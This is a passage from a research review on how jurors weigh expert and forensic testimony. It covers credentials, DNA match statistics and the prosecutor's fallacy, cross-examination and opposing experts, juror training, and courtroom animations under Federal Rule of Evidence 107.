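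*Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) examined this question with 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey. Each watched a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. One professor testified for the worker and another for the company. In some versions the worker's expert had degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer, and in others his degrees were from obscure colleges and he had published far less. He also used either plain terms, such as "liver disease", or technical ones, such as "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information.

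| Expert's credentials | Language | Voted for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious | Technical | 91% | 96% |
| Modest | Technical | 64% | 49% |
| Prestigious | Plain | 64% | 53% |
| Modest | Plain | 83% | 70% |

The prestigious expert was much more convincing than the less prestigious one when the testimony was technical. When it was plain, the less prestigious expert did somewhat better, but that difference could easily have been chance.

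The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because each group had only 12 to 16 people. The gap between 91% and 64% is about 11 of 12 people against 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues report that such a gap would be very unlikely if credentials made no difference (p = .001, by Fisher's exact test). But the same test on those counts gives a probability of about .09, even counting only gaps in the predicted direction. The estimates of what caused the cancer support the conclusion better.

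Cooper and colleagues unexpectedly found that the prestigious expert persuaded people more when he was harder to understand. They suggest that impressive language might itself have been a cue to believe him. If so, an expert with good credentials who only wants to win has a reason not to speak plainly.

Jurors have some reason to rely on credentials, since better-qualified experts may well be right more often. But they can rely on a forensic examiner's experience and ignore whether anyone has validated the method, which is a better cue because an examiner can spend thirty years using a method that doesn't work. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019), a review of the research, describes two experiments by Jonathan Koehler and colleagues on what makes forensic evidence convincing. The examiner's experience had the most influence. Scientific validation of the method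 had a modest effect in an online experiment and none in a realistic mock trial.

### What jurors do in real trials

Unlike the people in Cooper's experiment, real jurors hear cross-examination and discuss the case, and there is good evidence that they pay attention to the content of expert testimony. Arizona lets jurors submit written questions to witnesses, and Shari Diamond and colleagues studied fifty civil trials there. Hans reports that the jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8%, or about 15, were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. Videotapes of the deliberations showed jurors trying to work out whether the experts were right. Those who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

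This is hard to reconcile with the idea that jurors just pick the expert with the better CV. But lawyers normally go through an expert's credentials at the start of the testimony, so jurors who are impressed by the credentials have little reason to ask about them. We also can't tell from the questions whether jurors understood the answers.

Researchers have also asked judges in jury trials what verdict they would have given. In the best-known study, by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. Several studies found that disagreements were no more common in complex trials, which suggests that they don't come mainly from jurors' confusion.

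However, a judge and jury can agree and both be wrong if they believe the same mistaken expert, and only about 7% of federal judges majored in science or technology at college. Some agreement would also occur by chance. If judge and jury each convicted 80% of defendants at random, they would agree in 68% of cases.

Lempert reviewed thirteen complex trials that scholars or journalists had examined closely, and rated eleven of the verdicts as moderately or highly defensible. One of the problem cases was an asbestos trial with several plaintiffs, whose expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time. The jury awarded damages on the assumption that every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. The disease varies between patients, but the defence called no witness to explain this. The jurors had reasoned sensibly from the evidence they heard. In Milgrom and Roberts's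 model of competing speakers, the side that would gain from a missing fact supplies it, but in this trial the defence did not.

### Which research flaws jurors notice

Paying attention to content helps less if jurors can't tell good research from bad. In 2009 McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave jurors versions of an expert's study with different flaws, and the jurors noticed only a missing control group. McAuliff and Duckworth found the same in *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), in which 223 adults eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse case. The defence expert described his own study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility, which was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound, or experimenter bias.

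Suppose such a study finds that children make many mistakes after leading questions. Without a control group of children who answered neutral questions, nobody can tell whether the leading questions caused the mistakes. If the control group's children are older, age may be the real cause, which makes it a confound. Experimenter bias could arise if the interviewer knew what the researcher hoped to find and nudged the children toward it. Participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the one with a confound or the one with possible experimenter bias.

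A missing control group may be easier to spot than a confound because many people have learned to look for a control group. Hans cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of one. To spot a confound, the listener has to think of another explanation for the results, and the expert is unlikely to suggest one.

Jurors may also find it harder to judge evidence when it is part of a case. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* cites a 2011 experiment by Smith and colleagues in which people could tell strong evidence from weak when they saw it alone, but were less able to do so within a case. Even if people recognise good research, its quality may not affect their verdict. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* found that signs of a study's quality had no detectable effect on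 how guilty people thought a defendant was. However, the research always pointed to innocence and people had no other evidence to weigh against it, so the result doesn't show that quality is irrelevant.

How well opposing experts, cross-examination and training make up for these gaps is a question with its own body of experiments.

### What deliberation changed

Hans and several colleagues ran a mock trial that tested jurors' understanding before and after they deliberated. The case concerned mitochondrial DNA in hairs from a suspect's sweatshirt. People inherit this DNA from their mothers and usually share it with relatives on that side, so a match can't single out one person. The mock jurors watched a one-hour video in which two experts disagreed about the evidence, and then deliberated to a verdict.

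Jurors with less formal education understood less before deliberation and gained the most from it. This fits Diamond's observation in Arizona that jurors who had grasped the evidence explained it to those who hadn't. It is also an argument against the old practice of choosing special juries for their education, although jurors can accept a confident member's mistake as easily as a correct explanation.

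Some jurors also received help during the trial. Notebooks with the experts' slides and a glossary improved their performance, and so did a checklist that guided them through the decision. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference, perhaps because the trial was short. Jurors who worried about the dangers of science, or about contamination of the DNA sample, understood the evidence less well. The tests measured how well jurors understood the science. Jurors need that understanding to catch a mistaken expert, but it may not be enough.

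### What a DNA match says about the defendant

Jurors have particular trouble with statistics, even when nobody disputes the numbers. Suppose the defendant's DNA matches DNA found at a crime scene. An expert testifies that only 1 person in 1,000 would match by chance, a figure forensic scientists call the random match probability. A juror might conclude that there is a 99.9% chance the defendant left the DNA.

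But suppose 100,000 people could have left it. About 100 of them would match by chance, in addition to the person who left it. If there is no other evidence against the defendant, he is one of about 101 people who match, so the chance that he is the source is about 1%.

The juror who says 99.9% has committed the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that someone who is not the source would match (0.1%) with the chance that someone who matches is not the source (about 99% in this example). William Thompson and Edward Schumann, who named this error in 1987, also described a defence attorney's fallacy, the argument that the match is worthless because 100 other people would match too. But the match has raised the chance that the defendant is the source from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 101.

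How much the match proves depends on the other evidence. If a security camera shows that only ten people entered the building, the same match is very strong:

| People who could equally well be the source | Other people expected to match | Chance that the defendant is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1% |

Jurors seldom calculate correctly how many people would match a piece of evidence. Eldridge describes an experiment by Dawn McQuiston-Surrett and Michael Saks, who asked people how many residents of a city of 500,000 would have hair that looked the same as hair from a crime scene. The testimony contained everything needed for the answer, and the hardest version required multiplying 500,000 by 0.001. Even in the version where people did best, fewer than half got it right. Other researchers found that some people thought a 1 in 10 chance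 of a random match was stronger evidence than a 1 in 100,000 chance.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory made no mistake. In a large test of fingerprint examiners, the false positive rate was 0.17%, about 1 in 600. If a DNA laboratory made errors that often, an innocent person's chance of a reported match would be at least 1 in 600, even if the random match probability were one in a million. A juror who heard only the one-in-a-million figure would greatly underestimate the risk of a false match.

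### Ways of stating how strong the evidence is

An expert can state the same random match probability in ways that leave jurors with very different impressions. "The probability that this match occurred by chance is 1 in 100,000" makes another match sound almost impossible. "Out of every 100,000 people, one will match" makes it clear that other people would match, especially if the expert adds that a city of two million adults should contain about 20 people who match. Neither version is false. The second makes the prosecutor's fallacy less tempting, but by itself it may encourage the defence attorney's fallacy. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues want experts to use "natural frequencies", an approach better known from medicine, which also count the false positives.

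Many statisticians prefer the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the findings are under two explanations. In the DNA example, a match is certain if the defendant is the source and has a probability of 0.001 if someone else is, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.001, or 1,000. Jurors can then update the odds they had in mind before they heard the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

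With 100,000 possible sources, the odds that the defendant is the source start at 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives about 1 to 100, which agrees with the count of matching people. An advantage of this method is that the expert reports only on the DNA and leaves the rest of the case to the jury. But people who hear a likelihood ratio often mistake it for the odds that the defendant is the source.

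Examiners in fields without reliable statistics use phrases such as "moderate support" and "very strong support". According to Eldridge, people put these phrases in roughly the right order but treat "weak" and "limited" as interchangeable, and likewise "strong", "very strong" and "extremely strong". People can also take weak support for the prosecution as support for the defence, presumably because they think the prosecution would have offered something better if it could. In one comparison, only numbers avoided this effect. Hans reports that numbers also help jurors distinguish strong cases from weak ones better than equivalent phrases do.

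Everyday words can mislead more than technical ones. Forensic examiners often regard "match" as one of the weakest terms for linking a trace to a suspect. But when Thompson and colleagues asked people to compare statements, "match" seemed about as strong to them as a random match probability of 1 in 10 million. "Identification" and "individualization", which many examiners use for their firmest conclusions, seemed only about as strong as 1 in 100,000.

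In most of the studies that Eldridge reviews, people changed their minds in the right direction but by less than the expert's number implied. In one experiment the shortfall was a factor of over 350,000. Part of this shortfall may be reasonable, because a likelihood ratio in the millions usually leaves out the chance of a laboratory mistake, and a juror who suspects that mistakes happen should discount it heavily. People's existing beliefs about the type of evidence also matter. Eryn Newman and Thompson found that people gave DNA evidence about the weight it deserved and shoeprint evidence too little, and that this difference was larger than the effect of any presentation format.

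No format has solved all these problems. Raymond Marquis and colleagues proposed giving courts a table, much like the one above, that shows the results of applying the same likelihood ratio to different starting points. Jurors wouldn't have to do the arithmetic, and both fallacies would be easier to see. But when Eldridge wrote, nobody had systematically tested such a table on jurors.

### Explanations that jurors find satisfying

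*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,853 people read about a murder trial where an expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door belonged to the defendant. The more satisfying people found the explanation, the more expertise they thought the expert had, and the more often they voted guilty. In the first experiment, each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty vote. Whether the expert had a PhD or a bachelor's degree affected how people rated the expert but did not reliably affect their verdicts. That seems to conflict with Cooper's result, but Cooper's prestigious expert also had a better job and more publications, and the testimony in these experiments was fairly clear.

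These correlations could arise because people who already think the defendant is guilty are easier to satisfy. The third experiment therefore varied how the expert delivered the explanation. In one version the expert was clear and confident, and in the other the expert hesitated and kept saying "like", while giving the same conclusion for the same reasons. The clear version made the expert seem more knowledgeable but had no significant overall effect on verdicts, although there was a small indirect link through perceived expertise. Average satisfaction differed only slightly between the versions (6.06 and 5.67), so a bigger contrast might have had a bigger effect.

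None of the three experiments measured accuracy. Gittings and colleagues chose to measure satisfaction partly because people know whether they feel satisfied, even if they can't tell whether an explanation is correct. The expert reached the same conclusion in every version, so participants had no false testimony to detect. Gittings and colleagues advise lawyers to hire experts who explain things clearly, which lawyers can do even when the expert is wrong.

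To decide whether to defer to an expert, jurors need to know how often that expert's opinions on such matters turn out to be right and whether other experts agree, but many never hear this. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony in an Australian case that involved several forensic fields. The experts often left out or skimmed over essential information, particularly about their ability and whether other experts agreed, even though their reports could look complete by the usual standards. Without that information, jurors who can't check an opinion themselves have no good basis for trusting it.

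## Do opposing experts, cross-examination and training help jurors spot weak testimony?

When an expert doesn't mention how often a method fails or who disagrees with it, courts expect the other side to do so. The US Supreme Court relied on this expectation in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, over their children's serious birth defects. Lower courts rejected the research by the families' experts because other scientists didn't generally accept its methods. The Supreme Court replaced that test and told federal judges to decide for themselves whether scientific evidence is relevant and reliable enough for a jury to hear.

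The Court knew that judges would sometimes admit weak evidence, and it relied on three safeguards: cross-examination, contrary evidence, and careful instructions on the burden of proof (Austin, 2013, *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*). The burden of proof concerns how sure jurors must be before they convict, so explaining it may change their acceptance bias but won't show them which study is flawed. Many jurors don't understand the burden of proof. In one survey, fewer than a third of former criminal jurors knew which side had to prove its case.

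In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera describes an experiment in which judges were as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one. Jurors therefore depend on the other two safeguards.

### How to test a safeguard

To test a safeguard, researchers write two versions of an expert's testimony, one based on sound research and one on flawed research. Some mock jurors hear each version with the safeguard, and others hear it without. The researchers then check whether the safeguard widened the gap between how jurors treat sound and flawed testimony.

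In 1989 Brian Cutler and colleagues distinguished three possible results. The safeguard may have no effect. It may cause sensitisation, where jurors get better at telling sound testimony from unsound, or scepticism, where they believe all such testimony less. These invented numbers show the difference:

| | Jurors who accept sound testimony | Jurors who accept flawed testimony | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
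| No safeguard | 70% | 60% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Safeguard causes scepticism | 40% | 30% | 0.27 | +0.39 |
| Safeguard causes sensitisation | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Scepticism makes jurors less likely to accept any testimony, which changes only c, the acceptance bias, while sensitisation makes them better at distinguishing sound testimony from flawed, which raises d′, the measure of discrimination. Both cut acceptance of flawed testimony from 60% to 30%, so researchers can't separate the two effects unless they also test sound testimony. Several of the most encouraging experiments used only flawed testimony.

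### When a second expert testifies

In 2008, Lora Levett and Kovera published the first experiment to vary both the quality of the expert's research and the presence of an opposing expert. Their mock jurors read about a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert described a study of how leading questions affect children's accuracy. The study was sound in one version and had no control group in another. In a third, the researchers hadn't balanced the questions across children, so the leading questions might have been about things that were harder to remember.

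Some jurors read no opposing testimony. Others read testimony from a prosecution expert who disagreed but didn't discuss the study's methods. A third group read testimony from a prosecution expert who explained why control groups and balanced questions matter. If the study was sound, this expert admitted that its design was valid.

Jurors who read any opposing expert convicted more often and found the defence expert less credible and trustworthy, regardless of the study's quality or whether the opposing expert discussed it. The defence expert lost credibility even when the opposing expert conceded that the study was valid. If the explanation had educated jurors, it should have lowered their opinion of the flawed studies but not of the sound one.

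Scobie (2018) notes in *Considering Forensic Science* that every juror in this experiment read the defence expert's testimony, so nobody knows whether it influenced verdicts at all. Scobie adds that people may react differently to child abuse cases than to others, and that these jurors didn't deliberate. In a 2012 experiment by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Kana Wakabayashi, mock juries watched two experts disagree about bomb residue. The jurors debated both theories sensibly and made fewer mistakes about the evidence after deliberating. But every jury saw two experts, so the improvement may have come from the discussion alone.

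In their next experiment, published in 2009, Levett and Kovera investigated why an opposing expert makes jurors sceptical. They used a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff's expert had studied how men behave after watching advertisements with scantily clad women. In the sound version of that study, a comparison group watched advertisements that focused on the products. In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera attributes the scepticism to two rules of thumb. Jurors suspect that experts are "hired guns", and they take a disagreement between two experts as a sign that scientists in general disagree.

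Outside court, people are often right to treat disagreement between experts as a sign of uncertainty, such as when two doctors independently disagree about a diagnosis. But a party to a lawsuit can search for an expert who disagrees and pay that expert to testify, even if the research is sound and almost everyone else accepts it. Jurors can therefore learn little about the quality of the research from the presence of an opposing expert.

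The 2009 experiment also found that jurors became slightly more sensitive to the study's quality when the opposing expert discussed its methods. They rated the study as more valid if it had a comparison group, but this didn't affect their verdicts or how likely they thought it was that the plaintiff had faced a hostile workplace.

A second expert can also undo what the first one taught. In an experiment Cutler and Steven Penrod reported in 1995, a defence expert explained research on what makes eyewitnesses more or less reliable. Jurors who heard this expert alone paid more attention to how well the witness had seen the crime and how the police had run the identification. When a prosecution expert then described the limits of that research, jurors doubted the eyewitness more but paid less attention to those conditions.

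Opposing experts did better when they could show jurors how a flaw affects a result. Scobie describes an experiment by Jones and Kovera, published in 2015, that used a real study of soldiers in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. Soldiers who had a less stressful interrogation were better at picking out their interrogator the next day. In the flawed version of the testimony, the people running the line-up knew who had had the stressful interrogation and could have influenced the soldiers' choices.

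Some student jurors heard an opposing expert use a flow chart to explain what makes an experiment valid. They judged correctly whether the study was valid 71% of the time, compared with 49% to 58% in the other groups. If jurors were equally accurate on the sound and flawed versions, 71% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, and 58% to about 0.4. Students who saw the flow chart also convicted less often, but their verdicts didn't depend on whether the research was sound or flawed.

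### When a lawyer questions the expert

Cross-examination has an advantage over an opposing expert because jurors can hear the original expert, who has the most reason to hide a weakness, admit it. But cross-examination didn't help jurors tell good research from bad in the first experiment to test whether it could. In 1999 Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and Hebert gave undergraduates a harassment case in which the expert's research had either good or poor construct validity (how well its measures captured what they were supposed to). One cross-examination attacked the expert's qualifications, and the other asked about the research methods.

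The questions about methods didn't help students judge the research. Instead, the students relied on cues such as whether the people in the study resembled those in the case. For example, they found a study of undergraduates less persuasive than one of workers. That similarity is reasonable to consider, but it didn't show whether the study had measured the right thing.

A longer cross-examination helped jurors spot an easier flaw. Austin and Kovera had student jurors hear an expert on eyewitness memory whose study either had a control group or didn't. Jurors who heard detailed questions about methods rated the study as more valid when it had a control group. Those who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials rated its validity highly either way. This is evidence that cross-examination can sensitise jurors to a flaw, but many people already know what a control group is, and these students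 may have learned about research methods in psychology courses.

Jacqueline Austin Chorn (the same Austin) and Kovera then tested flaws that were harder to spot. Their 192 mock jurors considered testimony from a psychologist who had given a child an intelligence test. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarizes the study. In one version, the test was less reliable, meaning that it gave less consistent scores. In another, the psychologist expected a particular result before giving the test. Under cross-examination, she admitted that she had tested only children who school officials thought might need remedial classes, and that her expectation could have made the test invalid. In the sound version, she explained why this problem didn't arise.

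Even this open admission didn't help jurors tell the versions apart. For the less reliable test, the flaw may have seemed too mild, because the psychologist called its reliability "average", which doesn't sound like a reason to reject it. A mild flaw can't explain the result for the biased testing, where jurors may have heard that there was a problem without understanding how the psychologist's expectations could change a child's score. Jones and Kovera's flow chart dealt with a similar kind of bias, and jurors did better when they could follow how it might affect the result.

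The lawyers in these experiments followed a script that matched the quality of the research. Real lawyers have to find the flaws themselves and have a reason to attack sound research too. When Kovera and colleagues gave attorneys the same studies that judges had seen, 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, whatever its quality. They also questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. Jurors therefore can't conclude that research is weak just because a lawyer has attacked it.

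An accusation can damage an expert's credibility even if the expert never answers it. Austin describes a 1990 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues in which a lawyer began by attacking the credibility of a psychologist testifying in a rape trial. Jurors found the psychologist less credible after the psychologist admitted the charge, after a denial, and even when the lawyer withdrew the question following an objection. A lawyer could therefore make an honest expert seem less credible by asking a baseless question.

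Other experiments show that cross-examination can weaken an expert's influence, but not that it helps jurors tell weak testimony from strong. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, presented a hypothetical case to jurors at a county courthouse. The jurors found a forensic dentist less credible when a lawyer questioned him about the subjectivity of his judgment and about information that might have biased him. These are fair questions about a subjective method, but testing whether they help jurors tell the difference would also require some jurors to hear a dentist who had been shielded from that information.

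In 2009 Salerno and McCauley played 55 college students a civil trial in which the plaintiff's expert had sound research, while the defence expert's study was small and unpublished and lacked a proper control group (Fahs-Beck Fund, *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts*, 2021). Cross-examination moved the students' judgments in the right direction, as they found the defence expert less credible and the defendant more culpable. But the lawyers asked the plaintiff's expert about credibility and the defence expert about methods. Austin notes that questions about methods might have damaged a sound study just as much.

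### Rebuttals that changed jurors' minds

Two experiments on forensic evidence seem to support the Supreme Court's confidence in contrary evidence. In *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence*, Eastwood and Caldwell (2015) presented 155 people with a mock sexual assault trial based on a real case. The prosecution's expert overstated what a match between two hairs could prove. In some versions, a defence expert explained that hair comparison is subjective, that hairs from different people can look alike, and that there are no accepted statistics on how often this happens. Mock jurors who received this explanation were more likely to acquit.

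In *Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021), 1,716 adults eligible for jury service took part in a mock trial with fingerprint evidence. One group heard a defence expert explain the general risk of error in comparing fingerprints. A second group heard the expert say that this particular print wasn't suitable for comparison, and a third heard that the defendant hadn't left it. All three rebuttals changed how people saw the prosecution's fingerprint evidence, but the two about this particular print worked best.

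Neither experiment shows that jurors got better at telling weak testimony from strong. Eastwood and Caldwell used only overstated hair evidence, and Mitchell and Garrett didn't vary whether the prosecution's expert was right. Their most effective rebuttals were new claims that jurors couldn't check. An expert who wrongly excluded a guilty defendant could give the same testimony, and nothing in the results suggests that jurors would notice the error. "Battling to a draw" describes the result well, because jurors gave the prosecution's expert less weight without learning which expert was correct.

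Scobie argues that sensitisation is the right goal when some studies are sound and others aren't, but that researchers shouldn't always demand it. The problems with hair comparison affect the whole field, so there is no sound version for jurors to recognise, and an expert who makes them trust all of it less has done something useful. Many people trust forensic methods too much. Jonathan Koehler found that jurors put the risk of a false match below one in a million for five kinds of identification evidence, but the large test of fingerprint examiners mentioned earlier found a false positive rate of about 1 in 600.

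This is a good defence of the rebuttal in the hair experiment, but it depends on jurors knowing which fields deserve less trust. An opposing expert can also make them doubt sound research. Lower trust improves verdicts only when the evidence was weaker than jurors had assumed.

A defence expert can make the same mistake as the prosecution's. Simon Cole reviewed known fingerprint misidentifications and found that a defence expert had confirmed the false match in 18% of them. The competition in Milgrom and Roberts's model couldn't help in these cases, because neither side's expert had noticed the mistake.

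Jurors' own concerns and beliefs can also affect how they respond to opposing experts. In *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, participants first answered questions about how much false convictions and false acquittals worried them. The effect of the rebuttals depended on which worried them more. Hans describes a classic experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found a deterrent effect and one that didn't. Both groups were more convinced by the study that agreed with them, and they disagreed more afterwards than before. Jurors who hear two opposing experts could react the same way.

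### Training jurors before they hear the expert

Jurors might judge testimony better if they learned what to look for before the arguments began. Outside court, short training in statistics has helped people reason about everyday problems, such as how much a small sample can show. Timing seems to matter too. Austin describes an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues on a standard judge's instruction about eyewitnesses. Jurors who heard it before the evidence paid more attention to whether the witness had a good view. When they heard it afterwards, it affected their verdicts regardless of the view. In a second experiment, the same instruction made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling strong eyewitness evidence from weak.

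Juror training could cover faults that often appear in forensic testimony. Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld examined 137 trials that led to wrongful convictions and found invalid forensic testimony in 60% of them. The US Department of Justice has since written standard language for its examiners to use in reports and in court. Jurors who know this language can check an expert's testimony against it, which is much easier than judging whether the underlying science is right.

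LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues made a video to teach jurors about forensic science and tested it on mock jurors (*A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors Evaluate Forensic Expert Testimony*, 2023). Participants read a case summary and then rated five pieces of testimony that each broke guidelines. Those who had watched the video first rated both the testimony and the expert lower. LaBat and colleagues conclude that viewers recognised the violations.

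That may be right, but all five pieces of testimony were faulty, so a video that made people distrust every forensic expert would produce the same ratings. To rule this out, the study would also need viewers to rate testimony that follows the guidelines. If those ratings stayed high, the video would have taught people to tell faulty testimony from sound testimony.

The video is also neutral, so jurors should be less likely to dismiss it as the work of someone paid to help one side. But neutrality alone doesn't seem to be enough. In Eastwood and Caldwell's experiment, some jurors heard a judge explain the same problems with hair comparison that the defence expert described, and the judge's explanation had no effect on their verdicts. Austin and Kovera compared experts hired by one side with experts appointed by the court. The court-appointed experts didn't help jurors tell valid research from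 invalid, although only 71% of participants had noticed who hired the expert.

There is better evidence that clearly explaining a specific fault helps jurors. They got better at spotting weak testimony when a lawyer drew out the absence of a control group, and when a flow chart showed how bias could enter an experiment. In both cases a lawyer or expert for one side gave the explanation. In Chorn and Kovera's experiment, telling jurors that a fault existed was not enough, so the explanation probably also has to show how the fault could have produced the result.

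Some courts in Australia and Canada have tried to make experts less partisan. Under a procedure called "hot tubbing", the experts for both sides meet without their lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together about the remaining disagreements and can question each other. This could correct the false impression that experts who disagree about one point disagree about everything. Jurors would still have to decide who is right about the disputed points, which are likely to be the hardest to check.

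## Do charts, pictures and animations help people judge correctly?

Jones and Kovera's flow chart helped jurors recognise a flawed experiment. Lawyers and experts show juries many other visual aids, such as timelines and computer animations of a crash. These can make testimony easier to follow, but an animation can make a wrong account as easy to follow as a right one.

Courts try to control this risk by distinguishing evidence from illustrative aids. Security camera footage is evidence because it can prove who entered a building, while a timeline that a lawyer draws up from witnesses' testimony is an aid. Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains that such an aid adds no proof to the testimony behind it. A chart can be evidence if it summarises admissible records that are too long to examine in court. In an Alaska case, for example, the court admitted charts of how often children in state custody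 had moved between placements over six years.

### The federal rule on illustrative aids

Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has governed these aids in US federal trials since December 2024. *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* contains the rule's text and the drafting committee's note. A judge may allow an aid that helps jurors understand the evidence or a lawyer's argument, unless the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury, delay or wasted time substantially outweighs that benefit. The word "substantially" favours the side that wants to use the aid, since a judge can allow it even if the benefit and the danger are about equal.

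Jurors may take an aid into the jury room only if all parties agree or the judge finds a good reason. The committee worried that, without a witness or lawyer to put a chart in context, jurors might misunderstand it or give too much weight to the testimony it illustrated. If a judge sends an aid in, either side can require the judge to tell jurors that it isn't evidence.

According to *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025), at least 18 federal decisions had addressed the rule by September 2025. In one, a trade secrets dispute, a party had made videos from screenshots of two computer programs. The court would accept the videos as evidence if the party proved that the screenshots were authentic. Without that proof, the party could still show the videos as an illustrative aid.

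In a patent case, the jury used the plaintiff's chart during deliberations. The appeals court held that any mistake in allowing this was harmless, because the chart didn't differ materially from evidence the jury already had. Glover and colleagues think this reasoning may make judges more willing to let juries deliberate with aids that only organise existing evidence. State courts are starting to use the rule too. North Dakota's version, *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids*, took effect in March 2026.

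Under the rule, judges must predict whether an aid will help jurors understand testimony, not whether the testimony is true. A judge can approve a clear and faithful animation of an account that turns out to be false. Jurors then have to remember that they watched one side's version of events, not a recording. The patent decision also assumes that a chart can't do much harm if it adds no new facts. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly with animations.

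### Did he fall or jump?

In two experiments that Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn published in 1997, mock jurors watched a trial about a man who died after going off the roof of a building, then decided whether he had slipped or jumped. In one version his body lay 5 to 10 feet from the building, and in the other it lay 20 to 25 feet away. The shorter distance suggests a fall and the longer one a jump, according to Norris (2013) in *Computer-generated images influence trial results*.

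How far from the building the man lands depends on how fast he leaves the roof. If the roof is 60 feet high, he takes about 1.9 seconds to reach the ground. He must leave the roof at about 2 to 3.5 miles per hour, a walking pace, to land 5 to 10 feet out. Landing 20 to 25 feet out requires about 7 to 9 miles per hour, and someone who slips is unlikely to be moving that fast.

Jurors had to decide whether a man who fell from a building had slipped or jumped. Some only heard testimony about how far his body was from the building, while others also saw an animation. Jurors who saw a neutral animation were more likely to follow the physical evidence, deciding that he had slipped if the body was near the building and that he had jumped if it was far away.

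In the other experiment, each side used an animation to show its own theory. Jurors who saw the animations went against the physical evidence more often than jurors who only heard testimony. Many accepted that a man who slipped could land 20 to 25 feet away, because they had seen it on screen. Few people have a good sense of how far a falling body travels, so the jurors may have relied on the animation.

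Kassin and Dunn could tell whether the animations helped because they could compare the verdicts with an independent fact, the distance. Counting how many jurors chose a fall would have shown only that animations are persuasive. The distance isn't conclusive, since a man could trip while running, but it is a better guide than an animation made to support one side. Jurors' verdicts matched the distance more closely when they saw the neutral animation and less closely when they saw the partisan ones.

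### Why animations matter more in some cases than others

A later experiment on a mock murder trial also tested whether an animation helped only when it fitted the other evidence. 238 undergraduates read a transcript and heard the defendant's account of events, either on its own, with still pictures or with an animation. Other testimony supported the account in some versions and conflicted with it in others. The odds of an acquittal were 5.08 times as high with the animation. For example, if 30% of students would otherwise have acquitted the defendant, about 69% would have done so with the animation.

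The animation made acquittal more likely whether or not the other testimony agreed with the defendant's account, so it was merely persuasive, or close to it. It gave jurors no reason to ignore contradictory testimony, which should at least have made the account harder to believe, even though the defendant could still have been telling the truth.

Other animations have had no detectable effect. Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999), in *Seeing is believing; or is it?*, adapted a real case from Indiana in which a 16-year-old girl pulled out onto a main road and a delivery truck hit her car. Her expert calculated that the truck would have missed her by about 62 feet if the driver had slowed to the advised 40 miles per hour. Some mock jurors saw this in a series of animated simulations. Others heard the same figures and saw an aerial photograph and a chart of the road. In all, 525 students watched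 a four-hour trial and deliberated in 83 juries, which divided the blame like this:

| Share of the blame | Juries that saw the simulations | Juries that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The girl | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| The truck driver's employer | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| The State of Indiana, for the dangerous junction | 19.0% | 16.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the employer's share moved in the opposite direction from what Bennett and colleagues predicted. But the girl's lawyer in the real case interviewed jurors afterwards and was convinced that the simulations had been decisive. Jurors may remember a simulation vividly and mention it when they explain their verdict, even if they would have reached the same verdict without it.

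Several things could explain the difference from Kassin and Dunn's results. The simulations were a small part of a long trial, the juries deliberated, and the comparison group saw some pictures too. Jurors may also need less help to imagine a car crash. Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson found in 2006 that an animation influenced mock jurors in a case about a plane crash but not in one about a car accident. Most people have been in a car and can picture what the driver saw, but few know what happens in a cockpit. If familiarity is the explanation, animations influence jurors most on subjects where they are least able to notice a mistake.

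Lawyers often argue for visual aids because people remember them, but jurors can remember a misleading animation just as well, so better memory doesn't show that they judged better. Linda Morell found that people who saw an animation with an expert's testimony remembered more two weeks later than people who saw still pictures. In a 2013 experiment by Jaihyun Park and Feigenson, PowerPoint slides made evidence more memorable and more persuasive.

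### Accurate animations can still mislead

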